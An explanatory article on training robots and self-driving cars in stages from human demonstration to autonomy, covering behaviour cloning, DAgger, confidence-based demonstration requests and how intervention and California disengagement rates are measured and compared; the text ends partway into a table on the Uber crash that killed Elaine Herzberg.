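# Training robots and self-driving cars in stages, from human demonstration to autonomy, and judging readiness by intervention rates

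## The stages of training and the ways of counting interventions

Many robots and some self-driving cars learn from people in stages. First, people do the task while a machine records it. The machine then tries the task while a person watches and corrects it. Finally, it works alone, with someone on call for the cases it cannot handle. Along the way, developers count how often a person has to step in, and divide that count by the miles driven or hours worked to get an intervention rate. Developers, customers and regulators use this rate to judge how close a machine is to working without anyone beside it.

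A machine's policy is the program that turns what the machine senses into actions. Engineers used to write policies as rules. In newer machines, the policy is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training means adjusting those settings until the output fits a set of examples.

### From demonstration to working alone

The example here is an imaginary two-armed robot that packs goods into boxes at a warehouse bench. It is plausible because the company Ultra rents out robots that pack online orders. According to Material Handling Wholesaler, those robots fill poly bags and padded mailers, and boxes are to come next.

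Training starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. Usually the person moves the robot's own arms through a set of hand controls, which is called teleoperation. While the operator lowers a bottle into a box, for example, a computer stores the robot's camera images and joint positions moment by moment. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, the main attraction of the method is that the recordings come from the same robot that will later use them, so they match the movements it can make. But they are expensive because they tie up a robot and a person, and the newsletter's understanding is that only a fraction of them is useful. Somebody then annotates the recordings with labels such as the name of each step, whether the attempt succeeded and how good it was.

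The simplest way to train on this material is behaviour cloning. The network receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a recording and predicts the next movement. The training program compares the prediction with what the person did, adjusts the network to reduce the difference, and moves on to another moment. Imitation learning is the wider name for any training that makes a policy reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Ultra said in its Y Combinator launch notice that it had trained an early picking policy on about two hours of teleoperation, with two camera feeds as input and joint and gripper positions as output ten times a second. If the recordings ran at the same rate, two hours would give about 72,000 pairs of images and movements. Larger systems build on vision-language-action models, which are big networks that take a written instruction along with the camera images.

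In the next stage, supervised operation, the robot packs by itself while a person watches and can take over at once. If a flap springs back and the gripper closes on air, the person takes the controls, folds the flap and hands control back to the robot. An intervention is any human action that changes what an operating machine does. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) describe this stage as a loop in *RoboCopilot*. They collect a small set of demonstrations, train a first policy on them and run it. At each step, either the policy or the person moves the robot, and whenever the person does, the system adds the situation and the person's action to the training data. After each round, they train the policy further on all the data collected so far and run it again. They report that the policy needed markedly fewer interventions as it improved.

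Some developers add reinforcement learning, which is practice by trial and error with a score that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) compares the whole process to learning to assemble a cardboard box, where somebody shows you how, then corrects you while you try, and then you practise.

In the last stage, no one stands beside the robot. When it gets stuck, it signals a remote operator, who moves its arms over a network connection, finishes the step and hands back control. Ultra describes a similar arrangement in an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026). Its robots pack real orders in customers' warehouses, a remote team steps in when the model fails, and the team's corrections are used to train the next model. The stages therefore overlap, since a robot that customers already pay for may still be collecting training data. Ultra does not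 say whether its team watches the robots all the time or waits for an alert. If the team watches all the time, the robots are still in supervised operation, even though the supervisors are remote.

A robotaxi can go through the same stages. Human drivers supply the demonstrations in cars that record the road, the steering and the braking. Then a safety driver sits behind the wheel while the system drives. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a 2026 draft of new state rules, would require this person to watch the road and the system and be able to take over immediately. The next stage is driverless operation, in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. The developer restricts the car to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds and weather it is designed for. The developer may also have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,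 that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| | Packing robot | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who demonstrates | An operator who moves the robot's arms by teleoperation | Drivers in cars that record the road and the controls |
| Who watches | An operator at the bench or at a screen; later nobody, with an operator on call | A safety driver; later nobody, with remote staff on call |
| What happens when the machine stops | The order waits while a remote operator works the arms | The car waits or pulls over and asks for advice; if advice is not enough, someone goes out to it |

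A robot arm that freezes over a half-packed box usually loses a minute of work, but a self-driving car may freeze in a traffic lane, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it does until help arrives.

### Takeover, remote assistance and remote driving

A takeover is an intervention in which a person assumes control, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel. California's test reports long counted a closely related event, the disengagement, in which either the driver or the system switches off the automated mode during a test.

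Once the driver's seat is empty, people can help the car from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, a person sends information or advice while the car continues to do all the driving. In remote driving, the person controls the car's motion. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for these terms, gives an example of each. In its example of remote assistance, a driverless car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In its example of remote driving, a campus delivery vehicle has parked itself at the roadside after a failure, and a person drives it back to its yard by wireless control. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently. Roboticists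 use it freely to mean a person's control of a robot through a remote device, whether to record a demonstration or to rescue a robot at work.

Companies differ in how much remote driving they allow. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote to the US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot drive them at all. Tesla wrote to him that it allows remote driving only as a last resort. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10. Waymo ruled out remote driving in its letter, but mentioned a tool with which an agent could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo had used the tool only in training.

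Advice can still determine what a car does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The assistant's advice was an intervention but not a takeover, because nobody had touched the controls.

The levels of driving automation in the same standard classify systems by what the system and the person are each supposed to do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to respond if it issues a request to intervene. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, because it can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a safe place. Level 5 removes the limits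 of the domain. SAE International stresses that the levels depend on the roles the designers intended, not on how well anyone performs them. A Level 4 test car therefore stays at Level 4 even if its safety driver takes over every mile, so the level does not indicate the intervention rate.

### One shift, four rates

Suppose the packing robot works an 8-hour shift and completes 600 cycles, where each cycle is one packed order. A person intervenes 12 times, for 40 seconds each time and never twice in the same cycle. Let N be the number of interventions, T the length of the shift, C the number of cycles and d the average length of an intervention.

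| Quantity | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | N ÷ T | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 | How often will the robot break into somebody's day? |
| Share of cycles with an intervention | N ÷ C | 12 ÷ 600 = 2% | How likely is the next order to need a person? |
| Share of time under human control | N × d ÷ T | 8 min ÷ 480 min = 1.7% | How much human work does the robot use up? |
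| Average time between interventions | T ÷ N | 480 min ÷ 12 = 40 min | How long does the robot usually run before it needs help? |

All four measures describe the same shift, but they don't always change together. If the robot works twice as fast and still needs 12 interventions, the share of cycles with an intervention drops to 1%, while the hourly rate stays at 1.5. If better controls let the operator finish each rescue in 20 seconds, the share of time spent on interventions falls by half, even though the robot has not improved. The 40 minutes between interventions is an average, so eleven of the twelve might have come in a single hour after a new product reached the bench.

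These measures predate the current generation of robots. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) lists interventions per unit of time, the average time an intervention takes, and the ratio of operator time to robot time. Its example of the ratio is an operator who spends 5 minutes entering a route that keeps a robot going for an hour, or 1:12. The packing robot's ratio is 8 minutes to 480, or 1:60. This ratio limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after. At 1:60, the theoretical maximum is 60 robots, assuming that no two ever need help at once and that the operator loses no time switching between them. Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by "neglect time", roughly how long it can do without a person's attention.

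None of the four rates includes the time a robot spends waiting for help. Steinfeld and colleagues divide response time into the time it takes to deliver the request, for the operator to notice it, to work out what is going on, and to act. If the packing robot stands idle for a minute before each 40-second rescue begins, the shift loses 20 minutes, or 4.2% of its time, instead of 8 minutes.

It is not always clear which of these quantities a percentage measures. Physical Intelligence reports that an Ultra robot packed orders for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy" but does not define the figure. If it is a share of time, a person would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an 8-hour shift. If it is a share of orders, people would have helped with about 22 orders in a shift of 600. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, contributed to the same account and defined autonomy as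 a percentage of total time, with interventions counted separately per full load of laundry.

Intervention rates for cars are usually measured per distance driven, so they depend partly on speed. At one intervention an hour, a car travels 20 miles between interventions in slow city traffic and 60 miles on a motorway.

The numerator of an intervention rate needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator. Steinfeld and colleagues count only unplanned interactions as interventions, so a worker's scheduled pause of the robot to change a roll of tape is not counted. Fortune (2026) reports that Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, says it has roughly halved its "robot-caused interventions", a phrase that implies other interventions are left out. With driverless cars, one can count either the car's requests or the human answers. In Waymo's letter these two counts differ widely, because the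 car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent replies.

How often remote staff step in is not public. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked declined to say, according to his office. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially but gave no number. May Mobility objected in its letter that nobody has standardised such figures, so comparing them could mislead. Staffing figures are easier to find. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio measures how much help is available, and only loosely indicates how much the cars use.

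### A lesson and a measurement

For each of the packing robot's 12 interventions, the log contains the camera footage from before the person took over, the time of the takeover, what the person then did with the arms, and the time the policy resumed. Developers use this record in two ways.

The log of a takeover can be used for both training and measurement because the person who notices the failure also shows the remedy, at the same moment and through the same controls. For training, the valuable part is what the person did. An ordinary demonstration shows a competent human doing the task, while a takeover starts in a situation the policy caused, such as the flap already being crumpled, and shows how to recover. Physical Intelligence gives this as the reason for training on takeovers as well as on demonstrations. For measurement, the log matters because it shows that someone stepped in and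 for how long.

Calculating the intervention rate, though, also requires counting the 588 cycles in which nobody intervened. Those cycles don't affect what the policy learns from the 12 corrections, which would teach it the same thing if the shift had run to 6,000 cycles. A worker who reaches in and pulls out a jammed box by hand adds to the intervention count but leaves no arm movements for the policy to copy. An operator who wants good training material may step in before anything has gone wrong, which raises the count and makes it harder to interpret. Once the developers have trained on the 12 corrections, the robot starts the next shift with a new policy, and the rate of 1.5 interventions an hour was measured on the old one.

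## Learning by copying people, and why small errors add up (1989–2011)

Learning from demonstrations has a basic weakness that was already clear to the builder of ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). ALVINN was a neural network that steered the Navlab, a van belonging to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in the late 1980s.

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than on a human driver's steering. The input was a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings a moment before. These values fed 29 intermediate units, which fed a row of 45 steering units that ran from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active steering unit.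 After training, ALVINN drove along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre a second, slower than walking pace.

Pomerleau used drawings because real images would have had to cover a wide range of conditions, and a change in the camera's position would have meant collecting them all again. He still hoped to train the network while somebody drove, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

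In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then trained a network on a human driver's steering instead of the drawings. The new network was smaller, with only the camera image as input, 5 intermediate units and 30 steering units. While a person drove at about 4 miles an hour, the network learned to match the person's steering for each camera image. But a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contained no views from near the edge. And on a long straight stretch, the network received so many similar images that it lost what it had learned about curves.

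Pomerleau created the missing views with software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software then adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each shift. To keep the training set varied, the program held 200 examples at a time. Each new image and its 14 shifted copies replaced the ten examples on which the network's error was lowest and five random ones.

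Training took about 50 rounds of this, or five minutes of driving. The network learned from roughly 50 real images, and 14 out of every 15 examples showed the van in a position the driver had never put it in. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction. The system could steer at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour. He reported speeds and distances, but not how often a person had to take over.

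The trick worked because shifting an image of a road makes it look much like the view from slightly further left, and simple geometry gives the steering correction. It wouldn't work for a packing robot that has crumpled a box flap, because shifting a picture of an intact flap doesn't produce a picture of a crumpled one, and no formula gives the arm movement that would straighten it.

### The objective, and the states it leaves out

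Behaviour cloning, the method that ALVINN used, has an exact mathematical statement. Call the situation the machine is in at a given moment a state, s. The loss, ℓ(s, π), measures how far the action of a policy π in that state differs from what the person would do. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, behaviour cloning looks for the policy that will

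minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states that **the person** visits.

Once the machine works by itself, however, what matters is a policy that will

minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states that **π itself** visits.

The first is an ordinary prediction problem, much like filtering spam, where classifying one email doesn't affect the next. The second is harder because each steering decision affects the next camera image. Nobody can list in advance the states the car will encounter, because they depend on the policy and change whenever training changes it.

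Suppose ALVINN had trained without the shifted images. Given a familiar view of the road, the network steers slightly too far to the right. A moment later the van is 20 centimetres off centre, and the camera shows a view that is rare in the recording of the human driver. The network has had little training on such views, so it is now more likely to make another error. If it steers too far right again, the van moves to a position that is rarer still. More hours of the same good driving would do little to help, because they would add thousands of examples from the middle of the road and hardly any from the edge.

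### The bound that grows with the square of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can become. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. Let J be the expected total cost, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the person, averaged over the states the person visits. Then

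J(policy) ≤ J(person) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors added up one by one, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. For 200 steps, the two figures are 40 and 0.2.

The square comes from multiplying the chance of a slip by the number of errors that result, both of which grow with the length of the task. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, so every step from the slip to the end counts as one error. Over 100 steps, it has about a 9.5% chance of slipping. A slip results in about 51 errors on average, so the expected number of errors is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task roughly doubles both quantities, so the expected number of errors rises almost fourfold.

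This is an upper limit for the worst case. It holds when the penalty for each step is bounded and ε is the true error rate on the states the person encounters, which may be higher than the rate on the training examples. It doesn't account for recovery, so the machine may do far better on a task where it can easily undo its mistakes. Still, mistakes can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem, constructed by Kääriäinen, for which an exact formula gives the expected number of mistakes, about 4.7 for an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps.

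Under different assumptions, Schapire (2010), in *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, proved that the gap between the copy and the expert is at most of the order of √ε. For an error rate ε of 0.001, that is about 0.03, before multiplying by a factor that depends on the problem.

The bound matters for judging readiness because it allows two policies with the same low error rate on recorded driving to need very different amounts of human help on the road. Both may disagree with the human driver once in a thousand recorded moments. But if one drifts back to the centre after an error and the other drifts towards the ditch, the safety driver will have to intervene much more often with the second.

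### DAgger: let the learner drive and the person label

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies of their own. One trained a separate policy for every step of the task, which is impractical when the task is long. The other, SMILe, produced a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced both with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in a paper presented at a conference in 2011. The algorithm runs as follows:

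1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Pick any first policy.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for N rounds.
4. Decide who acts. At each step, the expert's action goes to the machine with probability β, and the current policy's action otherwise. In the simplest version β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the person demonstrates once and the policy acts from then on.
5. Run the machine for T steps at a time and record the states it reaches.
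6. Have the expert label each of these states with the action he or she would take there.
7. Add the labelled states to the dataset, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
8. Train the next policy on the whole dataset.
9. After the last round, return the policy that does best on a validation test.

If the van drifts towards the ditch in the second round, the expert labels those views "steer left". The policy is still in control, so the label does not change the van's course, and the expert keeps labelling the views that follow. The third-round policy is then trained on examples of the drift that the second-round policy caused. Pomerleau had to guess which wrong positions would matter and create images of them, whereas DAgger collects them by letting the policy make mistakes.

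To see how this restores roughly linear growth, let ε be the error rate on the policy's own states instead of the person's. Ross and colleagues prove that the limit then becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(person) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts perfectly from then on. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3, then 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 add at most 0.3. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car goes over a cliff, u is about 100 and the limit is back at 10. DAgger therefore gives linear growth only where mistakes are recoverable.

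The proof that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states uses the theory of online learning, which studies programs that must commit to a choice before each new batch of data arrives. For suitable losses, choosing the policy that best fits all the data so far is a "no-regret" method, which means that over many rounds its average loss comes close to that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In DAgger, each new batch consists of states that the current policy reached, so a low average loss over the batches means that at least one policy in the series does well on its own states. The number of rounds the proof needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

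The guarantee depends on how well the best available policy can match the expert in all the states that the whole series of learners reached, sensible or not. A network too simple to match the expert across those states will keep a high error rate however many rounds it trains. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still examines the condition under which interactive methods can avoid compounding errors in that case without excessive computation. The proof of the guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and the loss in neural network training is not generally strongly convex.

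The experiments used two video games and a handwriting test. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human player supplied the correct joystick positions for a track that floats in space, and the experiment counted falls per lap. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The behaviour-cloned policy did not improve with more of the player's laps, because most of them were alike. SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

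In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing against one. The behaviour-cloned policy often got him stuck there. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the simplest version of DAgger travelled 2,980 units on average. A version that let the expert act half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on reached 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the expert freed Mario early on and produced more varied examples.

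The gain was much smaller in the handwriting test, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. The program got 83.6% of the characters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depends on the program's earlier guesses, so a wrong guess has less effect on later ones.

Failure does no damage in either game, because the kart reappears on the track and Mario starts another stage. A physical machine can break when it fails. A planning program can also label any number of states, while a human teacher gets tired.

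### Why people find it hard to label without control

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues tried DAgger on a 420-gram quadcopter that had to fly between trees using one cheap camera (*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, 2012). The human pilots steered around trees early, so their demonstrations were mostly straight flight with trees off to the side. A policy trained on these demonstrations had no example of the hard turn it needed when a tree was close ahead.

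From the second round on, the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight, and a computer recorded the joystick's position as the label. People normally steer by watching the effect of each movement and adjusting. Without that feedback, the pilots could easily choose between left and right but could not judge how hard to turn, and often turned too far. The team added a line to the pilot's screen that showed roughly where the joystick would have sent the drone.

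Pilots also reacted late, because they had to respond to turns they hadn't chosen. The team therefore let them label the flight from a replay at a third of normal speed. Crashes remained a problem, because DAgger calls for labels in every state the policy reaches, including the last moments before the drone hits a tree. The pilot could take over or force a landing to save the drone, so many of those moments never entered the data. According to Ross and colleagues, the guarantee still holds if the program can learn a policy that stays within the states where the pilot doesn't intervene.

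The team also used these rescues to measure progress. They flew the drone at 0.35 metres a second in an indoor arena with artificial trees and recorded the percentage of scenarios in which the pilot had to intervene, which was zero after three training rounds. Each round used only 11 arrangements of obstacles, so this result is weak evidence of how rarely a pilot would have to intervene on long flights through a real forest. Outdoors, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometres of flight.

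Better screens may not solve the labelling problem. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that the corrections people gave while a robot acted could be highly inconsistent, and that ordinary demonstrations could work about as well as DAgger-style labelling when the policy was a flexible model, such as a deep network, with enough data. The bound makes this plausible. If more data and a better network reduce the error rate from 0.001 to 0.00001, the limit for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.1, even though it still grows with the square of the number of steps. For simpler models, DAgger-style labelling could still be better. Later methods give the person control of the machine during a correction, so the machine responds to what the person does.

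### A robot that requests demonstrations

DAgger requires a label for every state the policy visits, including those it already handles well. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, had already built a system that requests demonstrations only when it needs them. Before each action, it requests one if the current state is unfamiliar or if its confidence in the action it is about to choose is too low. A state counts as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest demonstrated state is at least three times the average spacing in the data. The confidence threshold is the average confidence of the program's wrong answers on demonstrations held back from training.

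If the state passes both checks, the robot acts. Otherwise it stops, waits for the teacher to choose the action, and adds that choice to its training data. The teacher can also correct an action the robot took with high confidence. The program attaches the correction to the state in which the robot made the decision, so if the car gets too close to another, the teacher can show that it should have changed lanes earlier.

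The main experiment used a simulated motorway with three lanes and two hard shoulders. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 60 miles an hour among cars doing 20 to 40, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing which decisions to demonstrate, after an initial 300 that were the same for every method and covered about a minute of driving. They then measured the share of time the trained car spent in contact with another car.

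| How the program obtained demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher chose them | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The car requested them, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The car requested them, with several automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Requests and corrections together (Confidence-Based Autonomy) | 703 | 0% |

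Training with corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the full method, but it required the teacher's constant attention, and the car made more mistakes. The car collided 278 times during training, compared with 188 times under the full method.

Training with the full method took about an hour and a half. The car's requests led to 83% of all demonstrations. Most of these requests came in the first few minutes, when the car encountered many unfamiliar states. Requests later became rare, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations.

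In the two versions that relied on requests alone, the car stopped asking for help but still hit other cars, so the fall in requests did not reliably show that it had stopped making mistakes. It made its remaining errors with high confidence, and only a person watching could catch them. Requests could also overstate the need for help. The full method used about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, and Chernova and Veloso attribute the extra ones to states in which the car would have acted correctly without asking. The same problem can arise when an obstacle is straight ahead with free space on both sides. If the teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right, the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking, although either choice is safe.

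In *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), Chernova reported similar learning curves for physical robots. She measured autonomy as the percentage of actions a robot took without a demonstration. Sony AIBO robot dogs learning to navigate to beacons requested many demonstrations at first, then quickly reached 80–90% autonomy but took longer to reach 100%. In a separate test, an AIBO received 53 demonstrations over five laps of a corridor, then completed ten more laps correctly without help.

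The teacher in the motorway experiment was one of the two authors, so it is unclear how well the method would work for someone who had not designed it. The method also assumes that the machine can pause whenever its confidence is low. The simulator stopped the traffic each time the car requested a demonstration, which would not be possible for a test car travelling at 60 miles an hour on a real road.

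## Safety drivers and California's disengagement reports (2012–2020)

On a real road, a safety driver has to step in while the car is moving. The best public description of the job is in the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At Uber, the safety driver switched on the automated mode with a knob and a button, then had to keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. The system switched off if the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians.

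Until the autumn of 2017, Uber sent two people out in each car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to note anything odd the system did. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, also used two, according to Fortune (2019).

California's legislature passed SB 1298, a law on autonomous vehicles, in 2012. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then wrote rules for testing them, which took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the notes in the California Code of Regulations, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00* (2014). Under these rules, printed in full in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), a company had to test its cars under controlled conditions first and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Each car needed only one test driver, who had to sit in the driver's seat, either driving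 or actively monitoring the system, and had to have held a licence for three years with an almost clean record.

### What companies had to report

The same rules required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements once a year. Under their definition, a switch out of autonomous mode was a disengagement if it followed a detected fault in the self-driving system, or if the test driver had to take over at once to keep the car safe.

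For each month, the company had to report the number of disengagements, the type of road, and their causes, such as bad weather or roadworks. It also had to report whether a planned test caused them, how long the driver took to take control after an alert, and how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode on public roads. A later version of the rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, kept the definition and extended the reporting requirement to companies with permits to test cars without a driver.

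Switching the system off because a shift was over did not count as a disengagement, since neither half of the definition applied. Companies did not have to say what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The rules covered only California, although Waymo and others also tested elsewhere. They also excluded driver-assistance systems that need constant monitoring, so Tesla did not have to report on the system it sold as "Full Self-Driving".

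### From annual report to ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives a single number, and a higher number looks better. The reporting years in this table run from December to November.

| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 5,130 | – | – |
| 2017 | about 5,600 | about 1,250 | – |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 118 |
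| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 145 |

The 2016 figure comes from Waymo's report to the state of 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles, which Anand quotes in the BuzzFeed News article *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. The 2017 figure for Waymo appeared in The New York Times, and the one for Cruise appeared in an Ars Technica article by Lee (2018). Waymo announced the rise to 11,000 in a blog post. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) cites that post.

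The last two rows come from Crowe's (2021) article in The Robot Report, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Crowe also gives the counts behind the 2020 ratios: Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, Cruise had 27 in 770,049 and Apple had 130 in 18,805.

Crowe ranked 29 companies by miles per disengagement, calling Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse" and the Chinese company AutoX "a distant third". AutoX had two disengagements in 40,734 miles, and with one fewer it would have come first. Two more disengagements at Waymo would have put Cruise ahead of it.

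Others used the reports to judge readiness. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited them in 2018 to argue that the technology was not safe enough to operate without a human driver who could take control. Crowe reports that both Waymo and Cruise had called the reports misleading. Yet Cruise announced that it had averaged more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2020, with none in the last three months. It called that last result "a 10x improvement" on a year earlier, though no multiple can be calculated from a count of zero.

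### What else moved the number

Companies read the definition differently. After a driver takes over, the company has to judge whether safe operation required it. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, producing "many thousands" of disengagements a year, the vast majority of them routine. Its count of 124 left out the routine ones. If the total had been, hypothetically, 5,000, counting every disengagement would have given 127 miles per disengagement instead of about 5,130.

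Uber's internal records show how much two counts of the same driving can differ. In the week of 5 March 2017, its cars drove 449 miles on a loop at Arizona State University and, according to Anand, averaged 1.3 miles between interventions. That works out to about 345 interventions. None was "critical", Uber's term for when the system handed control back or the driver took over to prevent a likely collision. Uber told BuzzFeed News that its total could include ordinary handovers near the end of a trip. The 1.3 miles is therefore not directly comparable with Waymo's 5,130 miles, because Uber counted nearly all interventions and Waymo counted only a selection.

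Disengagement rates also depend on the type of road. In the same week, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on Scottsdale Road, a straight street with several lanes, about half their average on the university loop. If a car has one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on motorways, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement when it splits its miles evenly. With the same software, it averages about 6,900 when it drives nine-tenths of its miles on motorways. California's figures could not be adjusted for this, because companies reported the type of road for their disengagements but not for their miles.

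Instructions to drivers also affect the count. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked for Waymo, wrote in the Robohub article that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable, so they often do so unnecessarily. He praised Waymo for replaying such moments in a simulator to see what the car would have done. The replay may show that the driver was nervous but the car was doing fine, that the car would have made a clumsy but harmless manoeuvre, or that it would have collided with something. A company that tells its drivers to wait a little longer will report fewer disengagements but leave the drivers less time to prevent collisions.

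Test software can be just as cautious. According to Templeton, when one of many internal checks fails, ordinary software usually logs a warning or handles the fault, but a test car may hand control to the driver as a precaution.

Companies also use road tests to try things that may not work. Waymo objected in 2021 that its testing covered different vehicles, software, environments and objectives, so the rate in any one year could not predict real-world performance. A team trying a new way of turning across traffic will probably need its drivers to intervene more often than one repeating a familiar loop with last month's software. The rules required companies to report whether a planned test had caused a disengagement, but the figure for miles per disengagement leaves this out.

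Companies have a reason to intervene less when outsiders judge them by their disengagement numbers. Boing Boing (2018) quoted a New York Times report that Uber's Arizona team saw a visit by the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as a critical opportunity to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. A driver on such a ride knows that intervening will spoil the demonstration, though nobody has shown that an Uber driver held back for that reason.

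Otto, Uber's lorry division, had used a similar test in 2016. Before its lorry delivered a load of beer in Colorado with nobody in the driver's seat, it completed five consecutive runs, 625 miles in all, without an intervention. Steven Shladover, who chaired a committee on vehicle automation at the federal Transportation Research Board, told BuzzFeed News that those runs showed nothing about whether the system was safe. Crashes happen when another driver does something stupid, he said, and a few hundred hours of driving will not produce those situations.

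These objections are strongest against comparisons between companies. A company that keeps its definition, routes and instructions the same can still learn something from its own trend. Uber's internal report compared each week with the one before, and showed a 15% increase in the distance between interventions on the university loop. Waymo's average distance between disengagements in California rose almost sixfold between 2016 and 2020, which would be hard to explain by nervous drivers or a few easy roads.

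But outsiders could not check whether the conditions had stayed the same. Waymo's largest jump, from 13,219 to 29,945 miles per disengagement, came in a year when the pandemic interrupted testing and the company's California mileage fell by more than half. Crowe defended the reports only as the best information available while there was no standard way to evaluate a self-driving car.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

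In December 2016, California stopped Uber's San Francisco trial because the company lacked the proper permits. Uber then moved some of its cars to Arizona, which did not require companies to publish disengagements. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

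The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
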